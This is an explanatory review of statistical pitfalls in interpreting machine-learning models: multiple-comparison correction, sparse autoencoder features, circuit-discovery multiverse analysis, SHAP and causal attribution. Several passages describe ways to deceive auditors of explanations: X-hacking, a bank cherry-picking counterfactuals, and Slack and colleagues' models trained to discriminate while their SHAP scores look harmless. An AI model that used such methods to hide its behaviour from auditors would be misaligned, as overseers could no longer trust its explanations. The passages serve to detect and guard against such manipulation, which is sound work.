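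The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict than Bonferroni. It controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false successes among the results that researchers accept. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.05 × 1/12, the second with 0.05 × 2/12, and so on. They find the last p-value that is below its own limit, then accept it and every smaller one. For example, the five smallest p-values might be 0.001, 0.006, 0.011, 0.015 and 0.040, with the other seven above 0.05. Five axes then succeed without correction, but only four succeed under Benjamini–Hochberg, because the fifth limit is 0.021, and only one succeeds under Bonferroni. The milder correction suits a search through thousands of features, where a few mistakes do little harm, but is less suitable when a paper's conclusion depends on a single axis, because that axis could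 be one of the mistakes.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for features of a small language model, Pythia-70M, that are related to whether a film review is positive, while controlling the false discovery rate. The method gives each feature an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the review's label, then selects the features that predict the label much better than their copies do. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, it selected 129 of the 512 most active features.

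Enkhbayar's results do not establish the paper's conclusions that at most 10% of the 129 selected features are false and that the unselected features are noise. The 10% is an average over many repetitions of the procedure, so the share in any one selection may be higher. A feature with a real but weak association can also go unselected. The labels came from people's judgements of the reviews, and even a perfect selection would show only which features are associated with sentiment, not which ones affect the model's output.

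Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example of the difference between association and causal influence. They used a statistical test with Benjamini–Hochberg correction to select 39 features for a task in which Gemma-2-9B completes sentences such as "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They disclose that they chose this example after seeing their overall results. In those results, features selected by estimated effect on the output produced larger changes on new prompts than features selected by correlation.

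Correction also addresses only chance findings. It would probably remove the scattered correlations with sentiment that Méloux and colleagues found in an untrained network, but it would not remove their probe's success on that network, which only a matched control would expose.

Reporting every axis with an interval has no statistical drawback, though it takes space and gives readers more to interpret. It also prevents misunderstandings in both directions. *Go Figure* (2025) discusses the picture of the dead salmon's brain, which showed only the results before correction. Many readers misunderstood the study's message even though the text repeated it. *Go Figure* recommends showing results before and after correction, along with effects below the threshold. For the surgical network, this would mean reporting 0.52 for malnutrition, with its interval, instead of "not significant".

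Leaving out one axis at a time costs almost nothing, since it needs no new experiments. The results in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) allow anyone to try it. The study took features that were especially active around a particular word and asked whether removing each feature harmed the model's predictions of that word more than its other predictions. It used separate data for naming the features and for testing them, and reports each combination of model and layer as well as the pooled result:

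| Model and layer | Features | Share supported | Pooled share without this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

The pooled share is 0.45, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.58, compared with 0.005 for matched controls. The last column, calculated from the others, never falls below 0.41, so no single row is responsible for the result. The separate rows are still useful because someone working with layer 4 of the smaller model should expect about a quarter of the names to hold up, not almost half.

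Leaving out one axis at a time can fail to show that one good result is carrying the average when two axes measure nearly the same thing. If the surgical team had scored both "inflammation" and "raised inflammatory markers" at 0.81, and the other three concepts at 0.52, 0.49 and 0.50, removing either of the first two would leave an average of 0.58, while removing both would leave 0.50. Closely related axes therefore need to be left out together.

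### When one strong axis is a real finding

None of this makes the inflammation result doubtful. An accuracy of 0.81 on 200 patients is almost nine standard errors above guessing, so it would remain significant after correcting for five tests, or even five million. Averaging it with the four failures would hide a real association, which is as bad as making the failures look better than they are.

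A strong result on one axis is a finding if the researchers named that axis in advance, or if the result survives a correction for everything they tried. It should also hold on new data and after controlling for obvious alternative explanations, such as severe illness. The claim must then name the axis, as in "inflammation is decodable from the network's activations", rather than make the unjustified broader claim that "clinical concepts are decodable".

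The researchers should be equally careful about saying that *only* inflammation is decodable. The interval for malnutrition reaches 0.59, so the activations may well contain a weak signal that 200 patients were too few to detect. They can say that inflammation is easier to decode than malnutrition with this type of probe, because the difference in accuracy is 0.29, with an interval of roughly 0.20 to 0.38. They need to compare the two scores directly because one score can pass a significance threshold and another narrowly miss it even when the difference between them is tiny.

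### Half a billion possible matches

There can be far more axes than a paper's main text suggests. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (Kenneth, Adams and colleagues, 2026) studied MolFormer, a model trained on molecules written as text strings. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to divide its activations into features, then looked for chemical patterns that matched each feature, such as a chlorine atom or a nitrogen atom within a nitro group.

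They trained autoencoders on five layers, with 3,072 features each, for 15,360 in total. Their library contained 2,473 patterns based on standard chemical software and another 2,483 that they generated from the molecules themselves. A feature's activity is a number, so they also needed a threshold for counting it as active, and they tried seven. That makes about 533 million combinations of feature, pattern and threshold. If each were tested for significance at the 5% level and no real associations existed, more than 26 million would pass by chance.

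Kenneth and colleagues fully scored only a shortlist of these combinations. For each pattern, they selected the 64 features whose activity differed most between atoms that fitted the pattern and atoms that did not, which still left at least 2.2 million combinations. They kept matches with an F1 score of at least 0.5, checked them again on separate molecules, and labelled each feature with its best-matching pattern.

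The second check sensibly guarded against luck, which was probably a minor problem with about 250,000 molecules in each set. The size of the pattern library is more worrying. With nearly 5,000 patterns, many of them variations on one another, a feature that responds to almost any regularity in the text has a good chance of matching something with a chemical name, and testing more molecules would only confirm the match. To find out how much the matches reveal about training, researchers could repeat the entire search on an untrained copy of the model and count how many features receive a name. Reporting the second-best pattern for each feature would also help, since a score of 0.71 means less if a different pattern scores 0.70.

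Interpreting features adds another search, which is harder to count. Kenneth and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict 21 properties relevant to drugs from MolFormer's features, and discussed the most influential features for four of them. For absorption in the gut, two of the top three features responded to halogens, which make molecules more fat-soluble and so help absorption. The third responded to double-bonded oxygen, which makes molecules more soluble in water. The researchers count this as meaningful too, because good absorption requires a balance between fat and water solubility. That is reasonable chemistry, but an explanation that fits features favoring either kind of solubility would have fit most features.

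Removing the top three features from the linear models did not noticeably reduce performance, but removing 512 or more did. A headline about halogens and oxygen would therefore describe the features that are easiest to name and leave out most of what the prediction depends on.

### Choosing the explanation first

The researchers discussed so far have been honest, if sometimes optimistic. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) examine how someone could deliberately mislead readers by searching through equally good models for one that gives the explanation they want. The name comes from *p-hacking*, which is trying different analyses until one produces a significant p-value. Every choice in the selected model may be easy to defend, so the deception is in not mentioning the other models.

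They trained a standard random forest on each of 23 datasets and found the forest's most important feature using SHAP, which scores how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. Then they ran AutoML software, which builds and compares models automatically, for an hour and looked for more accurate models in which that feature was no longer among the top three. About a third of the datasets had no such models, while in roughly another third, nearly every more accurate model qualified. In a heart disease dataset, several models more accurate than the original reversed the apparent effect of height. An analyst could present one of them as evidence that greater height lowers the risk, without mentioning that other models, including the original, showed it raising the risk or making no difference.

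A search designed to minimise a feature's importance while maintaining accuracy was faster. It found a suitable model within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets, and in less than six minutes for 14 of those. But for 20 of the 92 features that Sharma and colleagues targeted, it failed to find one in 12 hours. The result depends on whether other features carry the same information. If C-reactive protein and temperature both indicate inflammation, a model can rely on either, and the analyst can choose which one to call important. A model that ignores a feature with unique information will be less accurate.

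Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this in a published study. That is only mildly reassuring, since a reader who sees one model cannot tell whether it was done. They suggest that a reviewer with access to the data could train many models, plot how the explanation varies, and check whether the published explanation is an outlier. Preregistration would also help, but only if the plan covers the models and settings that an automated search could try.

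Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, propose a measure of how exposed a set of models is to X-hacking. They take all models whose performance is close to the best and find the feature that the largest share of them place among their top *k*. The score is

XHack = 1 − (share of near-best models that place this feature in their top *k*)

Across 28 datasets, the score was usually close to zero for models from the AutoML program AutoGluon and much higher for models from another program, H2O. The setup may explain some of this gap, because Woźnica and colleagues limited H2O to 20 models and had to measure importance differently for its neural networks.

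The score also depends entirely on the best feature, so it can hide variation in the others. Suppose every near-best surgical model ranks age among its top three features, while the other two places vary. The score is then zero. Woźnica and colleagues write that nobody can manipulate the explanation when the score is zero, but an analyst could still choose a model that features inflammation or one that features malnutrition. A separate score for each feature would reveal this variation.

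Selection is possible even with a single model. A *counterfactual explanation* tells someone what change to their details would have altered the model's decision, and usually many changes would have. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a woman whose loan application a bank rejects. The bank claims to give the explanation that changes the fewest details, which in this case is that she would have got the loan if she had been a man with a slightly higher income. The bank could instead give a longer explanation that doesn't mention sex. Or it could look at all the possible explanations, notice that one that omits sex ranks first under a different but reasonable measure of closeness, and claim to be using that measure.

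Hinns and colleagues tried a similar deception on real census data. Their simulated provider avoided any explanation that involved sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming only to minimise the number of changes. An auditor who checked the first ten people would have found nothing wrong, but checking 100 would have exposed the deception in eight cases. Hinns and colleagues conclude that setting the procedure in advance is better than relying on catching deception afterwards.

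### Running every defensible analysis

Researchers can publish everything a search finds instead of using it to find one convenient answer. A *multiverse analysis* repeats a study under every combination of reasonable choices. Steegen and colleagues introduced the term in 2016 for choices about data processing. Researchers often present the results as a *specification curve*. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes this curve as arranging the estimates in order and showing which choices produced each one.

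The resulting percentages depend on which options the researchers included, so they can't be treated as probabilities. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect. *IPMAN* (2026) reports that scholars tend to favour using a multiverse to study how choices affect results, rather than to summarise the estimates, but finds that current ways of presenting results don't support the first use well.

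Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied the method to circuit discovery, the search for the part of a network responsible for some behaviour. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation. Under Annex IV, this documentation must include the system's general logic and an assessment of measures that help people interpret its outputs. These requirements led Mahale to ask whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same circuit as evidence.

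Mahale used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and a standard task for circuit research. Given "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom handed the bag to", the model should continue with "Anna". The study varied seven analytic choices, taking every option from published software:

| Choice | Options | Pairs of claims that disagree once everyone makes the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure a circuit's performance | 4 | 59.4% |
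| How to switch off connections | 7 | 70.1% |
| Which objective to use in the search | 7 | 70.2% |
| Where to set the threshold for circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| How to alter prompts for comparison | 4 | 70.9% |
| Which version of the prompts to use | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which determines the sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Some ways of switching off connections don't use altered prompts, so there were 18,480 valid combinations. A software error crashed every run that used one of the seven search objectives, leaving 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The remaining 7,561 each produced a circuit and therefore a claim.

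To turn circuits into claims, Mahale wrote a fixed program instead of asking a language model, whose own variability would have affected the results. For the person overseeing the system, the program states whether the circuit lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. That allows nine different claims. If n_c combinations produce claim c, and N is the total, the share of pairs that disagree is

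F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

The result was 73.2%. If all nine claims had been equally common, it would have been about 89%. The most common claim, that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in early layers, accounted for 41.1%. The next, a sparse circuit in late layers, accounted for 28.5%. Mahale proposes that a claim is fit to file only if at least 80% of defensible analyses support it, or 90% or 95% under stricter standards. Even the most common claim here falls far short of 80%.

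The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. Mahale's program describes for them which part of the input mattered most. Even the simplest version, with only two possible statements, produced disagreement in 39.5% of pairs.

As the table shows, standardising any one choice would not eliminate the disagreement. Standardising how performance is measured helps most, but still leaves 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. The random seed hardly matters, so rerunning the same analysis with new seeds would have made the results look far more stable than they are.

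### What circuit size does to the averages

Some of the disagreement is less serious than it sounds because the circuits differ in size. The two most common claims, which Mahale says contradict each other, describe circuits of very different sizes, and a small core in the late layers could be part of a larger circuit that lies mostly in early ones. To check, Mahale compared only the layers named in the claims, and only for circuits with the same number of connections. Disagreement fell to 27.1%. This is much lower, but two analysts who find circuits of the same size should not disagree about where they are in more than a quarter of cases.

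The lower figure is an average that a few groups dominate. Mahale also reports disagreement for each circuit size, using the original nine claims, and the overall rate is 27.5%. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections always produced the same claim, and they make up about 40% of the same-size pairs. Among circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer, Mahale's figures imply that about 45% of pairs disagree. An analyst who wants a circuit small enough to understand should probably expect a rate closer to 45%.

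Size also distorted the comparison with random circuits. A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every part of the model, so it always produces the same claim. Over all sizes, claims from random circuits disagreed in only 67.7% of pairs, which would make the discovered circuits look less consistent than chance. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, claims disagreed in 27.5% of pairs for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. Circuit discovery finds something about the model, but not reliably enough for this use.

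Mahale's circuits mostly did different things and tended to succeed on different examples, unlike the circuits that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found in other experiments, which looked different but did the same thing. Half of all pairs of Mahale's circuits had an overlap of 4% or less in their connections. Pairs agreed about 60% of the time on whether an example came out right, but almost all of this agreement would be expected by chance given their overall accuracy.

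Mahale preregistered the analysis and its decision rules, and drafted abstracts for both possible outcomes before running it. This makes the main result hard to dismiss as selective reporting, but it did not guarantee that every planned measure was a good one. One preregistered test measured whether claims disagreed more than the circuits' behaviour did. They did overall, by 33 percentage points, but the gap fell below the planned minimum of 10 points at six of the ten circuit sizes. Mahale reports both results, and the breakdown by circuit size is more informative than the overall gap.

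The 73.2% is not the probability that two real auditors would disagree, because auditors would not choose settings at random and shared habits might make them agree more often. The surviving analyses are also spread unevenly across the four performance measures. One measure accounts for 52% of the claims because the threshold eliminated almost none of its circuits but most of the circuits from the other three. However, the study included only options from one software library, so the full range of defensible analyses is wider.

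The results cover one small model and one task, and Mahale doesn't predict whether a larger model would produce more disagreement or less. Mahale had preregistered a repeat on a second model, Pythia-160M, but had not run it when the study appeared in August 2026.

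## What feature attribution scores measure

Analytic choices also affect *feature attribution scores*, which divide a model's prediction among its inputs. Researchers often use these scores to support the name they give a rule. But even if C-reactive protein and temperature get most of the credit for predicting a complication, this doesn't establish that inflammation drives the surgical network's output. Some scoring methods give credit to inputs the model never uses, and even a perfectly accurate score doesn't show which concept an input represents.

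These researchers want *causal feature attribution*, which assigns each feature the share of an output that it causes, rather than what it is correlated with. Whether a method provides this depends largely on how it calculates what the model would have predicted without the feature.

### Sharing out a prediction

The best-known scores are *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Most models can't run with an input missing, so researchers choose a *value function* v(S), which stands for the prediction when only the features in the set S are present. With d features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

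φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The square bracket is the change in the prediction when i is added to S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when features are added in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's average contribution over all possible orders. The values for all the features add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the prediction with no features present, a property called *completeness*. Twenty features have over a million subsets, so software such as SHAP usually relies on sampling or shortcuts for particular types of model.

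The earlier rule for toxic molecules fires only if a molecule has three or more rings (x₁ = 1) and a halogen (x₂ = 1), so its output is x₁ × x₂. To score the features of a molecule that has both, we can compare it with one that has neither and add the features one at a time. The first feature added changes nothing and the second makes the rule fire, so each scores ½ when we average over both orders. If we instead compare the molecule with one that has the rings but no halogen, the halogen scores 1 and the rings score 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of scoring methods, uses the same formula to show that both results are correct answers to different questions.

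Lipophilicity isn't an input, so it gets no score in either comparison, and high scores for rings and halogens are not evidence that lipophilicity drives the output.

### Credit for an input the model never reads

Researchers usually compare a case with a whole population, so they must decide how to fill in the absent features. They can do it *conditionally*, taking values only from cases that match on the present features, or *by intervention*, taking values from all cases. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how much this choice matters with a model that has two identical inputs and uses only one.

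In a surgical version of their example, a network receives two yes-or-no inputs: whether the patient's C-reactive protein is high, and whether a doctor has ticked a box marked "inflammation". Half the patients have high protein, and doctors tick the box for exactly those patients. The network ignores the box and outputs 1 whenever the protein is high. For a patient with high protein and a ticked box, the calculation is as follows:

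| | Conditional | By intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with neither feature present | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prediction with protein only | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction with box only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Prediction with both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of protein** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Shapley value of box** | 0.25 | 0 |

The methods differ only when the box is included and the protein is left out. The conditional method fills in the protein from patients with a ticked box, who all have high protein, so the prediction is 1. The interventional method fills it in from all patients, so the average prediction stays at 0.5. Under the conditional method, the box therefore contributes 0.5 when it is added first and nothing when it is added second, for an average of 0.25.

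A researcher using conditional scores would report that "inflammation" mattered as much as the protein level, even though ticking or unticking the "inflammation" box would not change any prediction.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers often describe this as a choice between scores that are "true to the model" and scores that are "true to the data". Janzing and colleagues favor the first. They distinguish a patient's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The characteristics may influence one another, but the inputs affect only the algorithm's output, and anyone can enter a high protein level with an unticked box. To find the effect of one input, we should set it and let the others vary as they usually do, without adjusting them to match. This gives the network's average output under do(x), whereas conditional filling in gives its average output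 given x. The argument doesn't require knowing what causes what in patients.

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined absent features by their distribution conditional on the features present. Conditional distributions are hard to estimate, so they approximated them by drawing the absent features' values from all cases, as if the features were independent. Other researchers then developed more accurate approximations. Contrary to a common view of SHAP, Janzing and colleagues argue that the original approximation was right and that the later ones made the scores worse.

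They support this with experiments on linear models, in which interventional scores came closer to each feature's true contribution. But they defined this contribution as the feature's weight multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly what interventional Shapley values measure in a linear model. The experiments were therefore almost certain to favour interventional scores, so the case for using them depends on the causal argument.

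Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite view for applications in risk management. Their objection, as Sarpong and Commey explain it, is that the interventional method evaluates the model on combinations that never occur in the data, such as a high protein level with an unticked box. The model's outputs on such inputs may be arbitrary or deliberately misleading. Slack and colleagues showed that someone can train a model to discriminate on realistic cases but not on artificial ones, so that its SHAP scores look harmless.

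Interventional scores are still better for a claim about what drives the output. If an exact interventional score isn't zero, the output must depend on that input for at least some of the combinations tested, whereas a conditional score can be nonzero even when the output doesn't depend on the input. The objection that some combinations are unrealistic is a good reason to report how realistic they were. Conditional scores suit someone who wants to know how much a feature's value reveals about the likely prediction. The ticked box reveals a great deal, even though the network ignores it.

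A score of zero is harder to interpret with either method. In a linear model, a patient whose protein level is exactly average gets an interventional score of zero for protein, even if protein strongly influences the predictions for other patients.

### Gradients and the limits of any score

A *gradient* score measures how quickly the output changes as an input changes slightly. It takes little compute, since one backward pass through a network gives the gradients for every input, but it only describes the model's behaviour close to the case in question. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. The gradient there makes the feature look nearly irrelevant, even though the feature is responsible for the whole output.

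*Integrated gradients* fixes this by averaging the slope along a path from a baseline to the input, then multiplying by the distance between them. In the example, this recovers the full 0.993. The method is complete, but its scores depend on the baseline and the path, and the path may pass through unrealistic inputs.

Some gradient methods hardly depend on what the model has learned. Sarpong and Commey describe an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers. *Guided backpropagation*, a method that suppresses negative gradients, still marked similar pixels as important. Other gradient methods produced different pictures after the weights were replaced, and some have recovered planted rules.

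Different attribution methods disagree about the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey point out that such methods often measure different things, so their disagreement may not reveal anything about the model. They recommend treating a disagreement as substantive only after checking that both methods explain the same output, with the same features, baseline and value function, and that neither has a large approximation error.

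Bilodeau and colleagues proved an impossibility result that limits what scores can reveal. It applies to methods that are complete and *linear* (the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores), such as SHAP and integrated gradients. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, no method with both properties can also have a certain kind of faithfulness to the model.

A complete attribution method can give the inputs of two models the same score even when a small increase in the input would move the models' outputs in opposite directions. The models f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both output 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1. Any complete method that compares x = 1 with x = 0 must therefore give the input a score of 1 in both models. But at x = 1, the slope of f is +1 and the slope of g is −1, so a small increase in x raises the output of f and lowers that of g. Running each model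 again with a slightly larger x would reveal this difference, which the score does not show.

### What authors should not write, and what they should report

Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of statement from published papers that they say attribution scores don't support without strong assumptions about how the data arose:

- A feature caused the prediction.
- Raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score.
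- One feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon.

They are right about the last of these claims, which concerns the world. The others concern the model, so researchers can test them by changing the input and rerunning the model, without assuming anything about the data. The claim about one-unit changes often fails this test. For example, in a molecule that has both a ring and a halogen, each feature scores ½, but removing either one lowers the output by 1. The claim that a feature caused the prediction is more defensible if the feature's exact interventional score is nonzero and the paper states what the case was compared with.

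The survey also proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting scores. The entries on the right are invented for the surgical network:

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The network's predicted probability of a complication for one patient |
| Features and display | Twenty entries from the patient's record, with positive and negative scores |
| Baseline | 1,000 randomly chosen patients from the training records |
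| Value function | Absent features filled in by intervention |
| Path or sampling method | 2,000 random orders of the features |
| Guaranteed properties | Completeness, and no credit for inputs the network ignores |
| Approximation and randomness | The random seeds and a standard error for each score |
| Sanity check | Randomising the network's weights changes the scores substantially |
| Faithfulness and stability | How well the scores predict measured changes in the output, and how much they vary after small changes to the input |
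| Known failure modes | Protein and temperature are correlated, so some filled-in patients are implausible |

With these details, another team could reproduce the scores and interpret them. The checklist covers only features, so to support a claim about inflammation, the researchers would also have to report how they linked the features to inflammation, what happened when they changed inflammation, and how many scoring methods they tried.

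### Comparing scores with measured effects

Researchers can check whether features with high scores have large effects by intervening on the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this for features inside GPT-2 small. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations at layer 7 into 32,768 features, then trained a linear probe and a small neural probe to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They used SHAP and other methods to score each feature's contribution to the probes' predictions.

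For the main test, they took the 116 features that had a non-zero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of a validation set. They steered the model by raising the activity of one feature at a time at the last word of each sentence, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows rank correlations between scores and effects. An asterisk marks those that survived a Benjamini–Hochberg correction:

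| Probe and scoring method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear probe, the probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural probe, SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural probe, integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural probe, gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural probe, size of input weights | −0.011 | – |

Four of the 11 distinct correlations survived. Xie and Al-Moubayed report six of 15 because they count three methods separately, although these give identical scores for a linear probe. SHAP scores were weakly related to the size of a feature's effect but had no detectable relation to its direction. None of the results for the neural probe survived when Xie and Al-Moubayed steered at every word instead of only the last.

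For the neural probe, SHAP and the two gradient methods agreed with one another (correlations from 0.42 to 0.80) much better than with the measured effects. Similar rankings from all three methods were therefore poor evidence that the top features influenced the model.

SHAP scores are exact for a linear probe, so these results don't show that SHAP scored the probes inaccurately. But the scores describe the probe, and the interventions measure the language model, which may use different features. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison deliberately, because the claims people care about concern the language model. Their results are therefore a reason not to draw conclusions about the language model from a probe's scores.

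They also repeated the steering test on ten random samples of 20 features, and no correlation remained significant after a correction across all ten samples. This is weak evidence against a modest association, because 20 features are too few to detect one. For the linear probe, the correlation between SHAP scores and effect sizes averaged 0.264 across the samples, about the same as for all 116 features.

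### Why a null ablation proves little

Xie and Al-Moubayed used ablation in 100 sentences to compare two kinds of SHAP score: scores for the particular sentence, and averages over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, the sentence's own scores were far better at predicting the size of each effect across all features (an average correlation of 0.41 against −0.27), because many features with high average scores were inactive in any given sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Among active features, the sentence's own scores were no better at predicting size (0.20 against 0.29). They still predicted the direction of effects better, though weakly (0.14 against −0.31).

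In another experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew what had changed, either deleting a sentence's only emotional word or adding a short clause containing one. They made 100 pairs of each kind. SHAP scores identified the features whose activity had changed with an AUROC of 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions, barely better than guessing. The deletions did affect the model, whose preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that each deletion changed many features, each by too little to stand out.

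They conclude that when an ablation has no effect, researchers shouldn't infer that no feature carries the information. Redundancy can also hide a feature's effect. Suppose a network predicts a complication if either of two internal features is active, and both are active for a particular patient. The prediction reverses only if both are removed, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The measurement may also be too narrow, since a feature could affect many words other than "wonderful" and "awful". A null result shows only that ablating this feature alone had no detectable effect on this measure for these inputs.

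### Features that predict and features that cause

Even perfect scores for a model would not show which features cause the outcome in the world. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, present a method for estimating this from a table of data. For each feature, they want the average change in the outcome Y if someone moved the feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above:

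Δᵢ = E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]

They generated artificial datasets from 11 families of causal systems. Because they had built the systems, they could calculate the true effects. They trained a neural network to predict these effects from the data alone, then compared its estimates with SHAP scores for an ordinary predictive model. Each row below shows averages over 50 simulated systems, and the surgical examples are invented. SHAP scores are on a different scale from the effects, so they are best compared with one another.

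| Feature's relation to the outcome | Surgical example | True effect | FADO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Wound contamination | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Acts only through another feature | Smoking, which slows healing | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Shares a recorded cause with it | Using a walking frame, because of frailty | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Consequence of the outcome | Antibiotics to treat a complication | 0 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
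| Consequence of the outcome and another feature | Length of stay, which also depends on age | 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

SHAP scored a consequence of the outcome as highly as a direct cause, and scored the indirect cause very low. The scores describe the predictive model correctly, because it relies on consequences when they are available. But a hospital that interpreted the scores as causal effects would try to prevent complications by withholding antibiotics, which are a consequence of complications, and would ignore smoking, an indirect cause.

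Across eight kinds of simulated data, with 500 systems each, SHAP scores had correlations of 0.34 to 0.64 with the true effects, and FADO scores had correlations of 0.79 to 0.98. Correlating each feature with the outcome did at least as well as SHAP in all eight. These tests favour FADO because the data came from the kinds of system it was trained on. FADO also underestimates effects, often by about half in the table above, so Flaxman and colleagues recommend it for ranking features, not for measuring their effects.

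FADO did worse on some real data. Flaxman and colleagues took data from a marketing experiment that emailed randomly chosen customers, and added a column containing a noisy copy of the outcome, which was whether each customer visited the website. Changing that column could not affect visits, but FADO estimated its effect at 1.03 and missed the small effect of the email. In a laboratory device with adjustable lights, FADO estimated the effect of a passive sensor at 0.92, more than any of the lights, although the true effect was zero. FADO's uncertainty estimates did flag such sensors as unreliable.

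These failures are not surprising, because different causal systems can produce the same data. FADO in effect averages over the systems that could have produced a table, giving more weight to those that were common in its training, so its causal assumptions come from the training data instead of being stated explicitly. Flaxman and colleagues cite a 2026 theorem by Lee, Plečko and Bareinboim that, without causal assumptions, no method can satisfy every requirement in a particular set of requirements for explanations.

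They also note that interventional SHAP scores match causal effects in the world only if no feature influences any other. This is compatible with Janzing and colleagues' argument, which is about the inputs to an algorithm. Someone can change the protein level in a patient's record without changing the recorded temperature, but treating the patient's inflammation would probably lower both.

FADO analyses the patient records, not the surgical network. If it found a large effect for inflammation, that would be a reason to run a trial of anti-inflammatory treatment, but it would not be evidence about what drives the network's output.

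## Testing whether a concept drives the output

To test whether inflammation drives the surgical network's output, researchers have to change inflammation and see what the network then predicts. Rerunning the network is easy, but deciding what counts as changing inflammation is hard, and so is making sure that the predictions changed because of inflammation rather than a side effect of the edit.

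### Planning the intervention

Researchers should make four decisions before they see any results, and then keep to them.

Researchers first choose what to change. They can change the input, such as the C-reactive protein and temperature in a patient's record, or an activation inside the network. In a rule-based model, they can change one condition of a rule. Deleting a condition tests that condition, not the concept it is named after, and editing a rule extracted from a network leaves the network unchanged.

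Researchers then choose what to hold fixed. If the edit represents inflammation, protein and temperature should change together, while age, ward and length of operation stay the same. Any classifier that takes the network's activations as input should also stay fixed. Retraining it after removing a concept would test a different classifier, which may have learned to rely on something else.

The outcome measure needs to be fine enough to detect a change in the output. If the predicted probability of a complication falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the prediction is still "complication", so a count of reversed predictions would miss a large effect. Measuring something the edit should not affect, such as accuracy on another task, also helps.

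The matched control moves two unrelated readings by the same number of standard deviations as the inflammation edit. Suppose the inflammation edit reverses 90 of 300 predictions. If the control reverses 15, most of the effect is specific to the inflammation readings, but if it reverses 80, the network is probably just sensitive to unusual records.

### What each kind of intervention can show

In this table, h is a list of activations, μ is its average over many cases, and u is a vector of length 1 in the direction associated with the concept. The product (h − μ)·u measures how far a case lies from the average along that direction.

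| Intervention | What researchers do | What a well-controlled effect shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input edit | Change the record, image or text | The output depends on what they edited | Whether they edited only the concept |
| Concept removal | Erase differences between cases along u: h′ = h − [(h − μ)·u]u | The output depended on something along u | Whether u carries only the concept |
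| Ablation | Replace a component's activation with zero or an average | The output depended on the component's usual value | What the component carries |
| Activation patching | Replace an activation with its value from another input | The activation carries a difference between the two inputs that affects the output | Which difference it is |
| Steering | Add a multiple of u: h′ = h + αu | Pushing along u can change the output | Whether the model normally uses u |

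Suppose the average along u is 2, and one patient lies at 5 and another at 1. Concept removal moves both to 2 and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. Steering with α = 3 would instead move them from 5 and 1 to 8 and 4.

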